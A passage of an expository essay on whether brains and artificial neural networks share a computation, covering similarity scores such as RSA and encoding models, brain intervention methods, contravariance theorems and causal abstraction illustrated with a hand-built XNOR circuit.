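# Testing by intervention whether brains and artificial networks share a computation

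## Brains, artificial networks and the question of a shared computation

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected units, and neuroscientists use them as models of the brain. This practice is most advanced in the study of vision, where researchers can often use the internal activity of a network that recognises objects to predict how neurons will respond in a monkey looking at the same pictures. Recordings alone do not show whether the monkey and the network work out what is in the picture in the same way. Researchers can also intervene by changing something inside the brain and the corresponding thing inside the network, then checking whether the two respond alike.

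A recent experiment suggests how close the resemblance can be. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, trained three macaque monkeys to match pictures to one of eight objects. The monkeys did poorly at first but well by the end, even on 640 pictures they had never seen. The team then took artificial networks already trained on a large collection of images. In each network, they found the stage whose activity best predicted recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area, of monkeys without the object training. They then trained 660 networks on the monkeys' 800 training pictures, and 208 of them performed on par with the monkeys. IT cortex in the trained monkeys differed from IT cortex in the untrained ones on three measures of how clearly it separated the objects, and 59 of the 208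 networks had changed by a similar amount on all three.

This evidence does not establish that these 59 networks recognise an elephant the way a monkey does. The networks came from three different training procedures, in roughly equal proportions, and the three measures do not distinguish between them. The recordings also come from monkeys that were simply looking at pictures, so they show which IT activity goes with an elephant, but not what the rest of the brain does with that activity when the monkey has to choose.

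### Units, neurons and the path to IT cortex

*Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019) describes the most common type of unit in an artificial network. The unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One such function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation. In the networks most relevant here, units form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. The first layer receives the image, and the last gives a score for each object. All the activations in one layer for one image make up an activation pattern.

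Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error. Because nobody writes the solution into the network, researchers have to investigate the trained network to find out what solution its weights contain, much as they would investigate a brain.

A neuron receives signals from other cells through contacts called synapses and sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second. Researchers measure firing rates with fine electrodes, which often pick up several neighbouring cells. The firing rates of many neurons are the brain's counterpart to an activation pattern, but the correspondence is loose. A neuron usually has the same chemical action at all its synapses, whereas a unit can have a positive weight to one neighbour and a negative weight to another. One unit also does not correspond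 to one neuron, so Sörensen and her coauthors had to estimate how many units in a layer carried as much information as a single recording site.

Visual signals from the eye reach the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, at the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. They then pass forward through a series of areas, including V2 and V4, to IT cortex, along a route called the ventral visual stream. Neurons in V1 respond to edges, while those in IT respond to complex combinations of features. *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025) puts IT at the top of this stream, with inputs from V4 and V2 and outputs to the frontal cortex and regions of the temporal lobe. IT is therefore a natural place to look for what the monkey uses to tell a dog from a bear.

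*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made networks the leading models of IT. The researchers recorded responses at 168 IT sites to 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds. They had built a network to categorise objects, using no neural data. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's top-layer outputs to the recorded responses, then tested it on new images. (A regression of this kind is an encoding model.) The predictions captured 48.5% of the explainable variance, meaning the variation across images that was not noise. This was nearly twice as much as the best earlier models captured. The network's middle layers also predicted V4 responses well. Later work, recounted in *STSBench*, extended this ordering to V1, with early layers predicting V1 and later layers predicting V4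 and IT.

Some of the network's success in predicting IT responses could be due to object category alone, since IT neurons are partly selective for category and any system that sorts objects correctly will share something with them. Yamins and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical model that was given every object's category. It predicted IT responses above chance but clearly less well than the network did. The network and IT cortex therefore share more than correct categorization, though how much more is harder to say.

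### Behaviour, algorithm and physical realization

Suppose two pupils both answer 42 when asked for six times seven. One adds up six sevens and the other recalls the answer from a multiplication table, so they behave the same way but use different algorithms. If a pocket calculator ran the first pupil's repeated addition on transistors, it would share that pupil's algorithm despite being physically very different.

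The claim that a brain and a network compute in the same way is a claim about the algorithm. Kriegeskorte and Golan place artificial networks between two extremes: models of single neurons in great biological detail, and models of thinking that make no reference to biology. It is unreasonable to require a network to have synapses and spikes, but equal test scores are far from enough to establish a shared algorithm, as the example of the two pupils shows.

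Detailed measurements of behaviour can still reveal the algorithm, because different methods tend to produce different mistakes. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, collected more than a million choices from 1,472 people and five macaques on 276 tasks in which they chose which of two objects a picture showed. The leading networks of the time confused the same pairs of objects as the primates did, but every network failed to predict which individual pictures the primates would find hard. Simple properties of the pictures, such as the size of the object, did not explain this failure, and simple changes to the networks did not fix it.

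The timing of neural activity is another clue to whether brains and artificial networks use the same algorithm. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for pictures that primates handle better than feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. Activity good enough to identify the object appeared in IT about 30 milliseconds later for these pictures than for others. The delay suggests recurrent processing, in which signals travel round loops within and between areas. This does not quite prove that the algorithms differ, because, as Kriegeskorte and Golan explain, one can unfold a recurrent network into an equivalent feedforward one by giving each time step its own layer. The brain and a feedforward network may therefore carry out the same steps in a different arrangement, and one has to know what the steps are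 to tell whether they do.

### Observation and intervention

A car stops soon after its fuel gauge falls to empty, and someone who only watched might mistake the needle for the cause. Holding the needle at "full" would correct the mistake, because the car would still stop when it ran out of fuel. Draining the tank would stop the car, because the engine would have nothing to burn.

A causal model represents such knowledge as a set of variables (here the fuel in the tank, the position of the needle and whether the engine runs) and a rule for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes. In this model, fuel affects both the needle and the engine, but the needle affects nothing. Setting a variable means forcing a value on it from outside, regardless of its usual causes, and letting everything that depends on it respond. If someone sets the needle by holding it in place, the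 model predicts that the engine will be unaffected. Two models that fit the same observations equally well may disagree about what happens when a variable is set.

Mehrdad Jazayeri, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out in the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain* that showing an animal a stimulus is already a causal experiment, because the experimenter decides what the animal sees. But since the experimenter sets only the picture, the recordings show that the picture causes the activity in IT, not that the activity causes the choice.

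Work on mice shows how far activity that predicts a behaviour can differ from activity that causes it. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) trained mice to turn a wheel towards whichever of two striped patterns had the higher contrast. Activity rose across the whole upper surface of the cortex just before a movement. The team then silenced 52 sites, one at a time, on randomly chosen trials. Left and right choices shifted only when they silenced the visual cortex or one frontal area, and the mice then behaved as though the pattern on the opposite side were missing. Activity in the primary motor and somatosensory areas had predicted movement most strongly, yet silencing these areas had only minor effects on whether the mouse moved. This suggests that much of the activity accompanied movement without driving it.

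I should be no surprise that a lack of effect is harder to interpret than an effect.

Silencing a brain area may have no effect because neighbouring areas do the same job or the animal finds another way to do the task. Neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) build up activity while the animal judges which way a field of dots is moving. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* recounts that earlier experiments silenced LIP and found no effect on such judgements. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* later reported deficits, and compensation is the likely reason other experiments could miss them.

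The same reasoning applies to the monkey and its eight objects. One system might first determine whether a picture shows an animal, and then identify which animal or thing it is. Another might compare the picture with all eight objects at once. Both could give the same answers to every picture. But if an experimenter forces the first system into the "animal" state while showing it a picture of a car, it should choose among the elephant, the dog and the other animals. The second system has no such state. If the monkey's brain and the network both have one, and forcing it shifts their choices as the two-step model predicts, there is some reason to say that they share that model. This is the idea behind causal abstraction, the relation that holds when interventions on a detailed system and on a simpler model of it have corresponding effects.

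### Four ways of changing brain activity

Optogenetics uses light to excite or silence neurons that researchers have genetically modified to produce light-sensitive proteins. Its great advantage, according to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, is that it can target a single class of cell, which an electrode cannot do. Zatka-Haas and colleagues used it to silence cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) had macaques detect and report pulses of light delivered to IT.

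In microstimulation, a small electric current drives the neurons near an electrode tip, whatever their type. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* (Baba, Nishio and Komatsu, 2021) reports that microstimulation in and around a part of inferior temporal cortex whose neurons respond to gloss made monkeys more inclined to judge surfaces as glossy.

Inactivation temporarily silences neurons with light, cooling, a drug or a genetic tool. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, the experimenters injected the drug muscimol into a small region of face-selective cortex in monkeys. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces, but not significantly worse at detecting bodies or shoes, and recovered once the drug wore off.

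A permanent lesion destroys tissue through surgery, injury or stroke. The experimenter cannot undo it, and the brain has time to reorganise around the damage. Lesion findings from humans and macaques sometimes disagree, and *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* uses a task-trained network to reconcile them.

In an artificial network, the counterpart of any of these is a change to some numbers. A researcher can set one unit or a whole layer to any values, run the network, and then restore the original values. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on what it means to explain a network's workings, contrasts networks with the human brain on the ground that networks allow causal interventions. That seems too strong, given the experiments above. The main difference is that researchers have more control over networks. Current and light usually change the activity of many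 cells together, and may produce combinations that never occur naturally. Jazayeri gives the example of two neurons, one of which is normally quiet when the other is active. If an experimenter makes both fire and the animal does something strange, the result is hard to interpret.

### Trained on the task or fitted to the animal

A network can come to resemble a brain in two ways. A task-trained network learns to do something, such as recognise objects, and researchers compare it with the brain afterwards. For a fitted network, researchers adjust the parameters to reproduce an animal's recorded activity or behaviour. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) describes both approaches to V1, using a network trained on object recognition and training a network end to end on neural data.

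Only a network trained solely on the task can show that it and the brain reached the same solution independently, because a network fitted to neural recordings is expected to agree with them. Yamins and colleagues selected some networks for task performance and others for predicting IT responses. The best performers on the task predicted IT as well as the networks selected for prediction, but selecting for prediction did not produce networks that performed the task equally well.

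In task-trained networks, the order of the layers tends to follow the order of the visual areas, but a network can predict those areas well without such a hierarchy. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) showed this by training networks directly on brain scans of human V1 to V4.

The line between networks fitted to neural data and networks trained without it is not always sharp. An encoding model fits its regression weights to brain recordings even when the underlying network was trained without them. Sörensen and colleagues used IT recordings to choose which layer to compare, and selecting 59 of 208 networks for their similarity to the brain is also a mild form of fitting. A fitted network may well share a causal structure with the animal, and it counts in the network's favor if it predicts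 the outcome of an intervention that was not used in the fitting. Zatka-Haas and colleagues ran a similar test on a much simpler model, which added and subtracted the activity of visual and frontal areas in the mouse. The model predicted the effects of silencing those areas without being refitted.

The claim that a brain and a network share a computation raises three questions. The first is what intervention data could show in principle, and which rival explanations they could not rule out. The second is whether anyone can carry out the necessary tests on living tissue. The third is what experimenters have found so far by stimulating, silencing and damaging brains, and how much of it bears on the networks meant to explain those brains.

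## What similarity scores measure and what they leave open

The 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported for IT cortex is a similarity score, a single number that measures how closely a network's activity resembles recordings from a brain. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, gathered about 100 such measures from 14 software packages. The two standard ones are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and encoding models. Both start from two tables of responses to the same pictures, one from the brain and one from a layer of the network. Each row is a picture, and each column is a neuron or a network unit. The tables are hard to compare because nobody knows which column of one corresponds to which column of the other.

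### Comparing distances and fitting weights

RSA avoids this difficulty by comparing responses to different pictures instead of comparing neurons. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied it to data from ten people who had watched three-second video clips during functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. For one region of visual cortex, the team took the activity patterns for two clips, correlated them across the region's measuring points, and subtracted the result from one. This gives 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together and a larger number the more they differ. Doing the same for every pair of clips produces a dissimilarity matrix, a table with all the clips along both edges. The 102 test clips make 5,151 pairs. The team then built the same matrix from a network layer and correlated its 5,151 numbers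 with those from the brain to get the RSA score.

The score depends only on the distances between patterns, so a change that preserves those distances cannot affect it. Suppose one system has a unit whose activation equals a picture's shape value *s* and another whose activation equals its texture value *t*. The two units of a second system have activations (*s* + *t*)/√2 and (*t* − *s*)/√2. This is a 45-degree rotation, which leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. The two systems therefore match perfectly, although neither unit in the second carries shape alone. (With a dissimilarity based on correlation, this holds only for rotations that leave each pattern's average activation unchanged.) Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that extra copies of a unit do affect RSA, because they stretch the distances without adding information.

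An encoding model takes on the columns directly, by fitting a weighted sum of the network's activations to each neuron's responses, as Yamins and colleagues did. A layer often has more units than the experiment has pictures, in which case many sets of weights fit the responses perfectly and most of them fail on new pictures. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression, the usual choice, minimises

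‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *y* holds the neuron's responses, *X* the activations, *w* the weights, and λ sets how much large weights cost. The experimenters then freeze the weights, predict the responses to held-out pictures, which played no part in the fitting, and report how well the predictions correlate with what the neuron did or how much of its variance they capture.

Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. The noise ceiling is the best score that this variability allows. To estimate it, researchers show each picture several times, split the showings into two halves, average the neuron's responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is 0.64, a perfect model would correlate with either set at √0.64, or 0.8. A network that reaches 0.6 then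 gets a corrected score of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

Remixing the network's units in any reversible linear way, even one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, doesn't change the best unpenalised prediction, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Regression is more permissive than RSA in this respect, although the penalty brings back some sensitivity to stretching. A feature that barely changes the network's activity can receive a large weight and contribute as much to the prediction as any other, and features with no counterpart in the brain can receive a weight of zero without lowering the score.

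### Four pictures that vary in shape and texture

Suppose four pictures have shape and texture values of (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and one system responds only to shape while another responds only to texture. In both systems, the distances from the first picture to the others are 1, 2 and 3. The other three pairwise distances also match, so the two dissimilarity matrices are identical and the RSA score is 1. An encoding model also fails to distinguish the systems. With a weight of 1 on the shape unit, it predicts the texture neuron exactly, even for a held-out picture at (4,4).

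Shape and texture always change together in this example. If the experimenter varies them separately, with pictures at (0,0), (0,3), (3,0) and (3,3), the distances based on shape no longer match those based on texture.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the shape system | Distance in the texture system |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,3) | 0 | 3 |
| (0,0) and (3,0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0,0) and (3,3) | 3 | 3 |
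| (0,3) and (3,0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0,3) and (3,3) | 3 | 0 |
| (3,0) and (3,3) | 0 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is −0.5, and shape no longer helps a regression to predict texture at all.

Photographs contain many features that tend to occur together, such as fur and legs or sky and aeroplanes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that when features vary together in the stimuli, RSA scores can be high even between systems known to work differently. They call this a mimic effect.

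Better stimuli fix this problem. Researchers can vary the suspected features independently, and some have synthesised pictures for which rival models give conflicting results. But even with ideal stimuli, similarity scores compare only the information each stage carries, not how the rest of the system uses it. A brain area and a network layer might both carry shape and texture, laid out in the same way, while later stages of the network use only the texture and later stages of the brain use only the shape. Observing the monkey's choices would help, but those choices depend on the whole brain, and information about shape might influence them through a route that bypasses the recorded area.

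### Equal predictions, different lesions

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle demonstrated this gap on a small scale. They used scans of one person looking at photographs and took the average response of the fusiform face area (FFA), a region of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces. They predicted this response from a single layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with two kinds of regression. Ridge regression tends to spread weight over many units and allows negative weights. Lasso regression has a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and they also required that no weight be negative. The two methods predicted the FFA's response to 1,000 held-out photographs about equally well.

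The researchers then silenced the 1% of units weighted most heavily in the ridge regression and measured how far the network's accuracy fell for each of the 1,000 categories it could recognise. They restored those units and did the same with the top 1% from the sparse, positive regression. Across categories, the two sets of accuracy drops correlated at only *r* = 0.149, so either one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Silencing the units from the sparse regression reduced accuracy for categories such as trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often contain faces. Container ships and poles were among the categories most affected by silencing the units from the ridge regression.

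Both lesions were in the network rather than a brain, so the experiment cannot show which regression is right about the FFA. It involved one person and one layer, and a large ridge weight is a poor guide to importance when many units carry nearly the same signal. But both lesions used the same network and recordings. Only the mapping differed, meaning the rule for which units stand for the FFA, and the prediction score gave no basis for choosing between the two mappings. They lead to nearly unrelated predictions about damage to the FFA.

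Prince and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption behind each score about how the next stage uses the activity. RSA scores don't change when the activity is rotated, which would be reasonable if the next stage could read any direction in the activity equally well. In AlexNet-type networks, however, a unit passes on a signal only when its summed input is positive, so the direction each unit follows matters a great deal. Prince and colleagues therefore favour sparse, positive regressions, which keep the network's units closer to the way the network uses them. They also recommend testing candidate mappings by perturbation.

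### From a high score to a shared mechanism

The argument from prediction to mechanism usually runs quickly, and it helps to spell it out:

- The network predicts the brain's responses to new pictures nearly as well as the noise allows.
- The pictures are varied enough that a system relying on different features would have scored worse.
- A network layer and a brain area that carry the same information, up to the remixing that the score permits, do the same job in producing the choice.
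- The network and the brain therefore reach the choice in the same way.

Similarity scores are now high for some parts of the brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) report that the best networks predict monkey IT cortex about 90% as well as recordings from other monkeys do on the common benchmarks, and the figure is similar for mouse visual cortex. The best models of a region of monkey frontal cortex fall far short of that standard, and so do models of human auditory cortex on RSA.

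It is less clear what a high score means. Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step until they scored close to the maximum against real recordings from monkeys. As the scores rose, they checked whether a decoder could recover the variables of the monkey's task from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or to motion. On one dataset, two similarity measures approached their maximum while the artificial data still carried less of this information than the neurons did. These were plain regression without held-out data and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that is dominated by the directions in which activity varies most. CKA can therefore be high even when the artificial data lack a task variable, if that variable lies in a direction in which activity varies less. For a single dataset, the score at which the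 artificial data carried most of the task information ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2023) mainly dispute the claim that the pictures are varied enough. They argue that benchmark datasets do not test which features are responsible for a good prediction, so a network could predict well by relying on features that people ignore. They add that networks account for very few findings from a century of psychology experiments, and they want models tested in experiments that change one factor at a time. In later work, Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks predict IT partly by processing the backgrounds of the pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons themselves carry information unrelated to the object's category, so a good model of IT should carry it too. They also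 consider the classic controlled experiment limited because it covers only a handful of conditions, while real-world vision depends on more variables than anyone can list.

Both sides have a point, but their dispute is about which pictures to use. A controlled experiment of the kind Bowers and colleagues ask for changes the stimulus, so it can show that the network responds to texture where people respond to shape, but not what a particular brain area contributes to the response. The FFA demonstration exposed this gap. Finding that out requires changing something inside the system. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, makes the same point about benchmarks that reward prediction alone.

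Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to inferring that a network works as the brain does because it predicts the brain's activity. A network that works as the brain does should predict that activity, but a network that works differently might predict it too. The inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that a car must have an empty tank because it has stopped.

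A high similarity score cannot prove that a network shares the brain's mechanism, but the same limit applies to any science that argues from successful predictions to a theory. Feather and colleagues accept that data can only rule models out and never prove that one is correct. A high score can still raise the odds that the mechanism is shared, by an amount that depends on how often networks with a different mechanism would score as well. Suppose that 90% of networks that share the brain's mechanism would get a high score. If 60% of the others would too, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If just 5% of the others would, it multiplies them by 18. The dispute is therefore about how many networks with a different mechanism would score high, and the best defence of similarity scores is an argument that few would.

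### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) answer critics who doubt that such a simplified network can explain anything about a brain. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system and how their activities and organisation produce its behaviour. If the parts had to be individual neurons, no explanation of one monkey would apply to another, because no two brains have the same neurons. Anyone who says that two monkeys recognise objects by the same mechanism is already using a more abstract description. Cao and Yamins ask for a description that is abstract but still detailed enough to run, taking pictures as input and producing choices as output. They also want researchers to map the network onto the brain by the same principles used to map one brain onto another.

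This is a good answer to the complaint that networks lack spikes and synapses, but it does not by itself make a different mechanism unlikely. To argue for that, Cao and Yamins use the second part to introduce what they call the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it. Almost any rule will tell a white square from a black one, but few will pick out an elephant from any angle against any background. If evolution and training have both solved a hard problem, their solutions should be alike. Cao and Yamins also make a "no-miracles" argument that a network nobody fitted to neurons would be unlikely to predict them so well by coincidence. This argument is a little weaker because, as Yamins and Nayebi note, networks with random weights often predict neurons well above chance before any training, so part of a high score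 can come from the network's architecture rather than from its having solved the task.

Yamins and Nayebi have since turned the principle into theorems. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant) converts the summed inputs to one layer's units into the summed inputs to the other's, for every input in the task. They call the layers strongly aligned if the units pair off one to one, apart from differences of scale. Regression roughly tests for weak alignment. Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every unit in the earlier layer that the task uses has its own partner in the other network.

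The reason is the nonlinear function between the layers. Suppose the summed inputs of two units in network A are *s* and *t*, while those in network B are *s* + *t* and *t* − *s*. Each pair is a linear combination of the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero. A's outputs bend where *s* = 0 and where *t* = 0, but B's bend along the diagonals, where *s* + *t* = 0 and where *t* = *s*. No weighted sum of A's outputs has a bend on a diagonal, so if the next layers use these bends, a linear map can no longer relate them. So if the next layers are still linearly related, the units must already have had partners in the other network. If a layer has *d* units and the task needs at least *m* of them, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the units must have partners. For example, a task that needs at least 300 of 400 units guarantees partners for at least three-quarters of them.

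A second theorem concerns two networks whose final layers are weakly aligned. If neither network has redundant units, all their earlier layers are strongly aligned. The proof allows for exceptions, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. This would be remarkable for neuroscience, because agreement at the output would determine how everything upstream is organised.

The theorem may not apply to brains. Yamins and Nayebi assume that brains and trained networks have no redundant units and that learning does not steer them towards the exceptions, and they leave both assumptions for future work. The theorem also requires the outputs to agree on each picture, and no network that Rajalingham and colleagues tested could predict which individual pictures primates find hard. A version of the theorem tolerates some disagreement, but the permitted error multiplies at each step back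 through the layers. If each step doubled it, five steps would make it 32 times as large. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the real factors. The alignment also holds only for activity that the task's own inputs produce, and an intervention with an electrode or a laser may push neurons into patterns that no picture would evoke.

Evidence is mixed on whether networks become more like brains as they perform better. Yamins and Nayebi cite work in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained recurrent networks more alike, even as their weights grew more different. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found the opposite trend when they compared networks with monkeys. For each pair of categories, such as boats and chairs, they found the direction in the activity of V4 and IT that best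 separated the two. A picture's position along this direction shows how boat-like or chair-like it is for that monkey. They did the same for each network and then correlated these positions across pictures within a category. The correlation between two monkeys was about 0.57, while the correlation between 43 networks and the monkeys averaged 0.29. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, tended to have lower correlations with the monkeys (*r* = −0.70), and training on larger datasets did not close the gap.

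An ideal observer would use the direction that best separates boats from chairs, but a monkey may use a different one, so Qian and colleagues' analysis does not measure the monkeys' own decisions. Two monkeys are also too few to establish how alike monkeys are in general. Still, the result is some evidence against contravariance. A defender can fairly reply that the principle concerns two solutions to the same task, and that naming the contents of internet photographs is not the task that shaped a monkey's visual system. But in that case we can infer little from ImageNet accuracy about how few solutions remain.

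### Using other animals as the standard

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) build on Cao and Yamins's work to propose how much remixing a score should permit. They choose the strictest set of transformations that still maps a brain area in one animal to the same area in another as accurately as possible, and call it the inter-animal transform class. A network that needs a looser transformation to match an animal is not a typical member of the population.

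The researchers first developed the idea on copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. A linear map related two copies well before the nonlinear function at each layer, but much less well after it. They therefore undid the function, applied a linear map, and reapplied the function, which improved their predictions. They also checked that they could tell layers apart with this transformation. For each layer of each copy, let *a* be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and *b* its average dissimilarity to different layers. The specificity is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), so *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 would give 0.75. The new transformation beat plain regression on both specificity and prediction. An approximate version also predicted best in recordings from 31 mice, while ridge regression did best in human scans. Matching units one by one did worse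 on both measures in all three populations.

In the human scans, sparse regressions of the kind Prince and colleagues recommend also predicted less well than ridge regression and separated the brain areas less clearly. The two findings are compatible, because a mapping can distinguish V1 from V4 well and still pick out the wrong units to silence. Thobani and colleagues tested how well mappings separate areas, but not whether they pick out the right units.

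Their approach also requires mapping in both directions, as one would between two animals. Predicting the brain from the network barely separated several versions of a network that differed in how strongly training pushed neighbouring units to respond alike. The reverse prediction separated them clearly, because it penalises a network for features that the brain lacks. The researchers acknowledge that it may also penalise a network for features carried by neurons that nobody recorded.

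Feather and colleagues use the comparison with other animals as a pass criterion, which they call the NeuroAI Turing test. Researchers choose a measure of distance and calculate it between every pair of animals and between the network and each animal. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. To count as a model of the whole organism, it must also match the animals' behaviour. They acknowledge that poor data make the test too easy to pass. With two monkeys there is only one pair, and no rank test on so few distances could reach the usual 5% threshold, so the result would depend entirely on whether the network's distances look larger.

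By this kind of standard, linear scores can barely distinguish the best networks. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with 19 regions of human visual cortex and found that the best ones predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. Networks with different designs and training were nearly tied. RSA scores had not saturated in this way, but several networks usually matched the best one on those scores too.

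The team introduced alignment pattern analysis to separate them. They measured how well one person's V1 matched each of the 19 regions in someone else. The resulting profile was high for V1 and its neighbours, lower for regions further away, and much the same from person to person. Each region had its own profile. A network layer used as a model of V1 should therefore reproduce V1's profile. If it matches the higher visual areas just as well as V1, it is useful for prediction but doubtful as a model of V1. No network's profiles resembled the human ones as closely as people's resembled each other. The V-JEPA 2 family of video networks had the highest overall scores on both RSA and regression, but it reproduced the profiles of most regions poorly.

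This test is more demanding than scoring one region at a time, and it separates many networks that would otherwise have passed as equals. Two networks could still share every profile and differ in which regions drive the choice, because the profiles come from people who were only watching clips. The NeuroAI Turing test, as defined, is not limited to such data. An experimenter could silence V4 in several monkeys, silence its counterpart in a network, and test whether the network differs from the monkeys more than they differ from each other. The experimenter would first have to define which part of the network corresponds to V4 and what counts as the same intervention in both.

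## What it means for two systems to share a high-level model

Researchers who silence V4 in a monkey and its counterpart in a network need a definition of "counterpart" before they can test anything. The theory of causal abstraction provides one by specifying when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers now use the theory to check claims about what an artificial network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general mathematics. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the theory to an old question in the philosophy of mind: what would it take for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out an algorithm?

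### A circuit that compares two pairs

Suppose a child sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the relation within each pair is the same. The pairs match if each has two identical shapes or each has two different shapes. Two circles match two squares, and a circle with a square matches a star with a triangle, but two circles do not match a star with a triangle. Psychologists use this task to test abstract reasoning. People and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

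One obvious method is to judge each pair and then compare the two judgements. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this method as a circuit of seven variables, each of which is either 0 or 1. A1 to A4 stand for the four items. The circuit uses a single kind of gate, XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), C = XNOR(B1, B2).

B1 records whether the first pair is the same, B2 does this for the second pair, and C is the answer.

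This circuit is a causal model, like the model of the car and its fuel gauge. A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. Running the model means fixing the inputs and computing the other variables in order. For example, on the input (0,0,0,0), B1, B2 and C are all 1.

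A hard intervention forces a chosen value on a variable, as in holding the gauge's needle at "full". Formally, it replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant. If someone sets B1 to 0 on the input (0,0,0,0), C changes from 1 to 0, even though A1 and A2 are still equal. An interchange intervention takes the value from another run of the same system. The experimenter runs the circuit on a source input, say (1,0,0,0), records the value of B1, which is 0, and then sets B1 to that value during a run on a base input, (0,0,0,0). C again changes from 1 to 0, but the experimenter did not have to know in advance which value to impose. This is useful in a real network, where nobody knows beforehand which activations stand for "different".

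### A small network that implements the circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard also built a network for this task by hand. It takes four numbers, *x*1 to *x*4, and passes them through two layers of four units to a single output. The units in the first layer compute

*h*1 = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = max(0, *x*2 − *x*1), *h*3 = max(0, *x*3 − *x*4), *h*4 = max(0, *x*4 − *x*3).

When the first two inputs are equal, *h*1 and *h*2 are both 0. When one input is 1 and the other 0, one of these units has an activation of 1. The sum *p* = *h*1 + *h*2 is therefore 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a mismatched one, and *q* = *h*3 + *h*4 does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit gives the first two of these a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −0.99, so that

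*Y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *Y* | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network answers every input correctly if we read an output of 0 as C = 1 and any output above 0 as C = 0. To test whether it also works like the circuit, we need a mapping that specifies which units carry each variable and what their activations stand for. In our mapping, *h*1 and *h*2 together carry B1, with equal activations standing for 1 and unequal ones for 0, and *h*3 and *h*4 carry B2 in the same way. The mapping leaves out the second layer.

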